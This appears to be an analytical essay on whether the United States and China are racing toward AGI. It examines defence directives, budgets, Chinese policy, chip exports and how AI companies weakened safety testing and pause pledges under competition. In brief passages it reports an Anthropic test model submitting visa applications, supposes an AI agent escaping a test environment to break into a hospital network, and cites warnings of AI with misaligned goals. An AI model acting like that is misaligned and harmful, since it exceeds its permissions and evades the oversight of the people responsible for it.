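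The public memorandum never mentions AGI, but it does not rule out a secret AGI project, because Hegseth sent a classified annex separately. A very large project would be hard to hide. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $1.07 trillion, or 3.22% of the country's output by its own estimate. A project that took 0.4% of output, as the Manhattan Project did, would now cost about $130 billion a year, an eighth of that total. A smaller arrangement, such as paying a company to train a model on secret data, could easily stay hidden.

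### Trump's memorandum on national security

Five months after Hegseth's strategy, Trump gave similar instructions to all the national security agencies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, he ordered them to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but allowed them to develop their own where a commercial product would not meet security or mission needs.

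Trump also gave the agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules and close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what their own staff can use. He was concerned that soldiers and spies had worse AI than ordinary customers. This suggests that the government was not driving the technology forward, since its staff would then have had better AI than the public.

The stated goal is more ambitious, "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. The steps that follow are mostly about purchasing, hiring, training and sharing data, though the goal sounds like a decisive strategic advantage. AGI does not appear in the public text, but Trump ordered a classified annex here too.

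The part about computing power comes closest to a state AGI effort. Officials had 90 days to plan how the agencies would get enough of it, including secure facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Such facilities could train an advanced model as well as run one. But Trump presented them as a way to give agencies access to AI, and said building them would depend on funding from Congress.

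Trump also told agencies to help companies protect their best models from theft and from distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. If this works, it will preserve some of the American lead, which would help safety only if the United States used that lead to develop AI more cautiously.

The memorandum also contains some evidence against the fourth link, that racing leaves less time for safety. Trump told agencies to prioritise research into making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is very close to alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Commanders want weapons that obey them, so the military could fund some of the research that AI safety needs. Trump did not name a sum,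 so it is hard to know how much it would fund.

The memorandum gave Hegseth until early September to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

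Looser rules would support the first link if officials justified them by pointing to rivals. Trump had already complained in the memorandum that competitors used autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". But even very loose rules on autonomous weapons would not be evidence that the government wants AGI, because such weapons do not need it.

### The Genesis Mission

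In November 2025, Trump created the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme, with an executive order that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission is quite different from what the commission had proposed. It links the computers and scientific data of government laboratories so that researchers can train models for science and use AI agents to test hypotheses.

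The projects it funds are mostly specialised. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes an award announcement listing 12 projects from the department's Office of Science. One concerns separating materials at interfaces, and another uses several AI agents to reason about what lies underground.

Trump's June memorandum told the energy secretary to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security, and Hegseth plans to use its computing platform for weapons development. The mission could also contribute to AGI indirectly, because AI that carries out research could help start an intelligence explosion, and government laboratories could give such systems data and experiments that companies lack. But a government would have good reason to pay for faster science even if it had no rival, so the mission is weak evidence that military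 competition creates demand for AGI.

### The committee that Congress ordered

Congress mentioned AGI by name in the defence policy act that became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. When Senator Mike Rounds introduced the proposal in July 2025, he called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025).

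The committee's main duties are to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and limiting the risks of AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI;
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI;
- assess what adversaries may do with AI, "including any pursuit or development" of AGI, and plan defences;
- work out how commanders would supervise such systems and how people could override them.

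Congress wants the Pentagon to be ready in case somebody else builds AGI. It did not tell the committee to build AGI, and this section of the act provides no money for doing so. The phrase "any pursuit" leaves open whether adversaries are pursuing AGI.

The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must make the unclassified part public. The law did not require the committee to publish anything in 2026. The committee must also estimate what funding, staff and infrastructure advanced AI would require. A request for money to train an advanced model would be much stronger evidence of military demand for AGI than anything in the public directives so far, while a request mainly for money to test and install commercial models would support the view that the Pentagon is a customer.

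In June 2026 an amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon, again to study AGI and prepare for its effects on national security. Some supporters of such work explicitly cite competition with China. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a former Pentagon official argues that the department must prepare for AGI because China sees AI dominance as the foundation of a new international order.

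These proposals are a small part of what Congress does about military AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2025 act. Many aim to speed up adoption, but others require safeguards, such as a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses.

### What "super intelligence" means in Washington

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including spam filters. American government documents from late 2026 that mention "Super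 Intelligence" may therefore refer to ordinary AI.

Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" uses the same legal definition that his June memorandum used for "AI", so the two terms mean the same thing in official documents. That could change, because he also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

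In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office but said that its mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). In a press release reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, promised "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". Someone who knew only the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" would take this as a plan to dominate the world with it, but the same release describes the office's job as giving troops AI tools.

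The new name could still make the rivalry worse. Chinese military researchers who believed American state power was behind AlphaGo have more reason to worry about an office whose declared aim is military superiority through super intelligence. Officials in Beijing may also react to the name without checking the legal definition.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, it is a task force that coordinates policy. Its purpose is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the announcement quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

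The task force's early work has been about oversight. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build a system through which companies report hacks and other incidents. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

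The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. The administration prefers a voluntary accord with AI companies, which Trump calls "morally binding", and in September the vice president praised the policy of working with them instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Fear of falling behind China may be one reason for this policy. But the administration also dislikes regulation in general, and companies lobby against it, so it is hard to tell how much rivalry with China contributes to the policy.

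### Military and private money

Budgets are often a better guide than orders to what a government wants. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, the first time it had given them a separate heading. About $9.4 billion of this was for aerial drones. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors to expect roughly $650 billion of combined capital spending that year, most of it on data centres and chips for AI. The Pentagon's request was about 2% of that amount.

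The gap is much wider for the most advanced models. If Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each received the full $200 million their Pentagon awards allowed, the $800 million total would be about 0.1% of the technology companies' planned spending. Some of that spending would pay for ordinary cloud services, but the difference is too large for this to matter much.

Hegseth's strategy depends on this private money. He wrote that the Pentagon would make use of the "hundreds of billions" that investors are putting into American AI. Unlike in the Manhattan Project, companies pay for most of the work, and the government asks for access to the results.

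A government can also speed up AI without paying for it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, promised faster permits for data centres and their power supplies. If electricity limits how quickly companies can build, a permit granted a year sooner may speed up AGI more than any military contract. The plan is therefore better evidence than the defence budget for the third link, faster progress. But the plan was meant to secure economic and technological leadership as well as military strength, so only part of the effect would come from military rivalry.

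### Scharre's test of an arms race

Hegseth wrote of "the AI arms race" as an established fact. Five years earlier, Paul Scharre had argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no such race. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with far more uses than a missile or a tank. He thought civilian AI would probably matter more than military AI in the long run because it makes the whole economy more productive. A government that agreed with him could badly want AGI for economic reasons, without thinking much about war.

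Scharre took his main test for an arms race, growth in military spending, from Michael Wallace's 1979 study of great-power disputes. Wallace counted a rivalry as an arms race only if two or more comparable rivals increased their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and did so because they were competing with each other. Military spending normally grew by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but by more than 10% in an arms race, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon had spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, and concluded that this was far too little to count as an arms race.

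American military spending as a whole now comes much closer to the threshold. Congress provided about $839 billion in the defence bill for fiscal 2026, and another law added roughly $113 billion of one-time money for that year. The growth implied by the Senate committee's proposal for 2027 depends on the starting point:

| Comparison | Before inflation | After inflation |
|---|---|---|
| One year, from the 2026 bill alone | 28% | About 24% |
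| One year, from the 2026 bill plus one-time money | 13% | About 9% |
| Yearly average since fiscal 2020 | 6% | About 2% |

These figures assume inflation of 3% in the past year and an average of 4% a year since 2020. The proposal would be the largest annual discretionary defence budget in American history in real terms, as the Senate Appropriations Committee points out, but it follows several years of slow growth. Congress may approve a different amount.

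One year of rapid growth does not meet the rest of Wallace's definition. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year, which is fast but below the threshold. The Senate committee did blame the American increase on foreign rivals (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), but it also said that American military operations in 2026 had exposed a shortage of munitions. Its list of areas for extra money includes munitions, shipbuilding, missile defence and drones, but not AI as a separate item, so any arms race here is mostly about other weapons.

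Growth in spending on AI alone is harder to measure because nobody counts that spending consistently. The $13.4 billion request for 2026 was about 1.4% of the Pentagon's total request, twice the share that Scharre reported for 2020. But the 2020 figure covered AI research and development, while much of the 2026 request would buy drones, so comparing them does not give a reliable growth rate.

The test also cannot detect a race to AGI. Most of the money comes from companies, which Scharre took as a further reason not to call the competition an arms race. Two states could race to AGI through private companies while their military budgets stayed flat, and they could spend far more on shells and ships without getting any closer to AGI.

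Scharre saw dangers in military AI even without an arms race. He called the situation a security dilemma and warned that armed forces might cut corners on testing if they merely believed they were racing. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The same effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

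The programme manager blamed a funding deadline for the missing tests. No rival was about to field a similar aircraft, so the haste came from the Pentagon's own budget process. Hegseth's strategy creates similar pressure. He told his AI office to rank projects by speed and impact, and to base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. A manager might therefore skip tests to improve those results, even without thinking about competition with China.

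## Whether China is also racing toward AGI

American advocates of racing usually justify it by pointing to China. China's armed forces are adopting AI quickly, and several leading Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI before the United States, which a race between the two states would require.

### The Chinese armed forces

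China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) showed formations of unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines.

Purchasing records are better evidence than parades. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy studied 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment. The largest group of contracts was for autonomous vehicles. Scharre put the Pentagon's AI spending in fiscal 2020 at $5 billion, but his figure covered research and development, so we can't tell from the two figures which military was ahead.

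The PLA has since turned to general-purpose models too. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year referred to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used one. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the PLA can use them without paying the company. Chinese military demand may therefore do even less than American demand to fund the next model.

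Chinese military writers also have doubts about military AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence experts worried about poor data, weak sensors and whether commanders could trust AI in combat. Further testing would help with these problems more than AGI would.

### What Chinese companies want and can afford

Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

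In 2026, Chinese developers also talked openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to catch up with Anthropic at this. In September, 35 Chinese researchers described five levels of self-improving AI, according to *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (The Rundown AI, 2026). By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to the LessWrong essay *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

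The essay gives the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception. If that impression is right, these companies have less reason to expect that winning the race would bring world domination, and less reason to fear losing control.

Chinese companies have far less money and computing power than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the average that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its worldwide dataset of large AI systems, and China had 15%. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the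 true shares could be quite different.

Even so, Chinese models are not far behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, and in the autumn it still measured the American lead in months. These comparisons cover only released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gap may be larger.

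A gap of months matters even if Beijing has no interest in AGI. If American developers stopped for a year to work on alignment, Chinese companies might catch up by continuing their ordinary commercial work. But followers learn from the leader's published methods and train on its models' answers, so they would probably slow down somewhat with less to copy. The size of that slowdown is unknown, and it affects the case for a pause more than official slogans do.

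### What the government has said

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of AGI and to its risks.

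Transformer points out that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that matches or surpasses people. An American reader could therefore easily read more ambition into the Politburo's statement than its members intended.

Later plans are mostly about using AI. The AI+ Initiative of 2025, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It sets targets for adoption of new AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The country's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 does mention AGI, but its only commitment is to "explore development paths" for it.

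The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which according to Transformer would be necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI through ever larger models. This is stronger evidence than the wording of the plans, because it would be easier for officials to pursue AGI without mentioning it in a document than without the computers.

*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. AGI might threaten that control. Some Chinese scholars also doubt that today's AI is worth so much investment. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) summarises an article in which Jiang Yuhao argued that heavy spending by American companies had produced few efficiency gains outside the technology industry.

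The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* argues that China is pursuing "AGI supremacy" by building the chips and other infrastructure that AI depends on. But China would need the same infrastructure to run ordinary AI in factories and hospitals, so building it is weak evidence that AGI is the goal.

China is not racing in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, judging by its published policy, because its main aim is not to reach AGI first. That is not the main aim of most American directives either.

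### Official warnings about superintelligence

Official language changed in late 2026. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom jacquesthibs cites, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The government's latest AI safety framework also warned that AI might show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

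These warnings could lead to restraint or a race, because officials who take an intelligence explosion seriously have reason to fear both building superintelligence and the United States building it first. *Qiushi* did not call for slowing down, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese policymakers still largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government that trusts its ability to control AI may worry less about developing it quickly.

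CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* in August, before the *Qiushi* article. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, examined how AGI could increase or reduce each country's power. He warned that China might reach AGI first through a surprise breakthrough, and pointed to its strength in robotics and other "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world.

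Some prominent Chinese scientists give this warning more weight. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, both think AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. If they are right, China's robot makers could matter more than its shortage of chips, and comparing data centres would underestimate China's chances of building AGI. The United States has a clear advantage if larger language models are enough to reach AGI.

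Stokes also wanted the US government to study whether it could use diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military force to stop China from reaching AGI first. Chinese officials who read the proposal would learn that at least one American strategist considered an attack on their country's AI projects an option. AGI would not require a national race, though, since a company might achieve it by accident.

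### The argument that Americans built the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, concludes in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that the US and China compete over AI, but disputes the claim that both are trying to reach superintelligence first so as to dominate the world.

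The article in Transformer, which draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, traces how American companies have used China to argue for what they wanted:

- **Less regulation.** In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
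- **Military contracts.** Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and its fellow campaigner Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.
- **Help with growth.** OpenAI's advice on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for building data centres and loosening copyright rules.

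Some investors profited too. After warning that the free world's survival was at stake, Aschenbrenner started a fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI attract money partly because nobody can yet check claims about a distant future. This argument applies less now that some experts expect superintelligence as soon as 2027.

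Concern about the dangers of AI was a motive alongside profit. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to researchers who worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, and says that this concern became a focus on China in 2021 and 2022. Some of the people who shaped the policy took existential risk seriously and supported the controls because they feared that an authoritarian state would reach AGI first.

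The evidence about lobbying shows why Americans might exaggerate, but not what China wants. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors infer China's aims from its plans and spending. These support their view, though modest spending may reflect a shortage of advanced chips and capital as much as a lack of ambition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption to both industry constraints and government policy. If Chinese companies gained access to many more chips and still put most of their effort into applications, the case that they are not racing would be much stronger.

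Much of the case also dates from before the recent talk of self-improving AI. The claim that China's government is not racing has held up better than the claim that Chinese companies have little interest in AGI, and the claim that China ignores the risks has held up worst. According to The Wire China, American policymakers hear that China has little intention of regulating AI and hardly discusses its dangers, but the safety framework and the *Qiushi* article contradict this.

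### How a false belief could come true

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the belief that it is racing spreads. The United States might restrict China's access to chips in the belief that China was racing. Chinese leaders might then conclude that AGI must be very valuable, or that the United States meant to use it against them, and start their own programme. American officials would take that as proof that they had been right. The missile gap shows how long a false belief about a rival can last even without such a response.

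Some of these steps have already happened. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, on a trade blacklist. Transformer reports that at a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that Trump's AI Action Plan, which begins with a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. In June 2026 the US government put Anthropic's most advanced models under export controls, partly because it feared that Chinese military or intelligence users would obtain them.

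China has responded to some extent. In January 2025, days after Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project, the Bank of China promised AI companies a trillion yuan over five years. China has also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that the consensus in China was that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Most of these measures protect an industry against being cut off and do not amount to a programme to build AGI.

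American officials could mistake China's actions for a race toward AGI even if it is not racing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing, and that the chance of China building its own advanced chips is 90% if it is racing and 60% if it is not. Seeing China build them should raise the analyst's estimate that China is racing from 30% to about 39%. But if American export controls make the chance of China building its own chips 90% in either case, the estimate should stay at 30%. An analyst who overlooks the effect of American policy will become more suspicious each time China reacts to it.

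Military AI could have the same effect. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Fudan University commentary on Trump's June 2026 memorandum, argues that when one country speeds up its military use of AI, others are likely to adjust and feel pressure to catch up. China and the United States also each know little about how the other uses military AI or how closely people supervise it. The commentary does not predict a race to AGI, and China could catch up in military AI by adopting existing models faster.

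### Selling chips to a rival

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is weaker than Nvidia's best chips but still useful for advanced AI. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would have little reason to let its main rival buy chips that could help build it.

The decision makes more sense if the government sees AI as an ordinary strategic industry. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant getting the world to use American technology, and argued it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". But Nvidia also wanted the sales, so the decision may reflect the company's influence as much as the government's beliefs.

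The Commerce Department has since tightened the policy somewhat, adding restrictions that also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week, in November 2026, that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

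Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If so, China's behaviour seems inconsistent with an urgent race. A government that expected a decisive contest in 2027 would presumably buy every good chip it could get and worry about dependence later. China seems to be preparing for a long competition, or at least one in which being cut off is a greater danger than a few months' delay. This argument is weaker if Chinese companies are smuggling chips or renting them abroad, because they could then get computing power without ordering it openly.

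### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts considered the working groups important even though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test environment and broke into an American hospital network, US officials might take it for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick and believable explanation through the incident channel could stop them from retaliating. Thorbecke suggests that companies and researchers in the two countries should have their own direct channels, which could be faster than going through governments.

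After the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", in addition to the pledge to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. That pledge resembles one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

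Keeping humans in charge of major attacks might prevent an accidental war, but it does not slow the development of AGI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither government has promised to limit the size of its models or to let the other inspect its data centres, although either promise would do more to slow a race. The talks are therefore better evidence that both governments want to avoid a crisis than that they want to slow AGI development.

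The talks have at least continued despite new restrictions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the latest American chip controls among the strains on US-China relations, but Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Global proposals

China presents itself as the main supporter of international rules for AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi, in Shenzhen, urged the United States to work with China on AI security and to keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation.

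China's proposals may be sincere, but they would also serve its interests if it meant to race. Rules that slowed the most advanced developers would hold back American companies more than Chinese ones, and a new organisation in Shanghai would increase China's influence. A harder test, drawn from formal models of restraint, is whether the country that is behind would stay paused if the leader paused first, and China has not had to make that choice.

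On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN cannot impose such a framework on the United States or China, because both can veto binding Security Council resolutions.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that neither the United States nor China signed. The call could improve testing at some leading companies,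 but it gives the two governments no assurance about each other.

### What a secret programme could hide

Public sources cannot rule out a secret Chinese AGI programme. In 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos that China had not announced. The discovery showed that outsiders can spot large construction projects, but also that China will begin a major military expansion without saying so.

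A state AGI project would be hard to hide if it needed a huge new data centre, but much easier to hide if the state borrowed computing power from several companies, stole an American model or backed a small team with a better algorithm. The PLA can also keep its most sensitive contracts out of public procurement records, so the published contracts may give a misleading picture of what it wants.

China could also start a race quickly. The Communist Party has the power to order Chinese companies to share their chips, researchers and models with a national project. The lack of such a project in late 2026 is good evidence that China isn't racing now, but the United States would have little warning if Xi changed his mind. American officials can see most of what an AGI project would need, but much of it already exists for commercial reasons, so its presence wouldn't show that a project had begun.

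## How AI companies treat safety under competition

AI companies decide how long to test a model and whether to release it, so if racing leaves less time for safety, those decisions should show it. But a company can hurry for several reasons, some of which have nothing to do with war. It may want to launch before an American competitor, fear China, or want to keep the armed forces as a customer.

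### Time for testing

The best-documented cuts in testing had commercial causes. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months to examine GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2024 the company's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o, according to the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024). OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before it knew the results, and released the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. It later said the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners.

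By April 2025, some testers had only days to test OpenAI's models. The Financial Times' sources blamed the need to keep up with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process faster. Both explanations may be true, but automated tests are better at repeating known checks than at finding dangers nobody has thought of.

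Chinese competition has hurried an American AI company at least once. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". DeepSeek was competing for users, though, so an equally good French model would probably have had the same effect.

Fear of China affected safety testing more directly in May 2026, when Trump dropped a draft order that would have made companies submit new models to the government for a safety review. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), David Sacks and others had convinced him that a 90-day review was too strict and would help Chinese competitors. Sacks favoured a hands-off approach anyway, so China may not have been the only reason.

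The delay was short. Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, alarmed officials. In August they told the largest developers that the government would check new models for the ability to make biological weapons or break into classified and nuclear systems. The checks exempt open models, which anyone can download and modify. Many Chinese models are open.

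### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The first version of this policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Later versions added a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

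OpenAI put a similar clause in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the decision and judge that relaxing them will not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also promises to remain more careful than the competitor. If two companies both kept this last promise, they could not lead each other to keep lowering their safeguards, but a careless third company could lead both to lower theirs. The clause applies whether the competitor is in China or California.

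On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally pause development. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

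Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping the company's model training while competitors continued would not help anyone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. It added that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

This is strong evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. The argument is reasonable if a pause by one company would achieve nothing, but every company near the front can make it. The new condition may also never apply, because several companies have models of similar strength and none can be sure that it leads. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited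 this decision. According to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

Anthropic's reasons concerned other developers and the lack of regulation, which suggests commercial pressure. Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum on the same day, which could point to military pressure too, but the ultimatum was about how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's main model, not when Anthropic should stop training.

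### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

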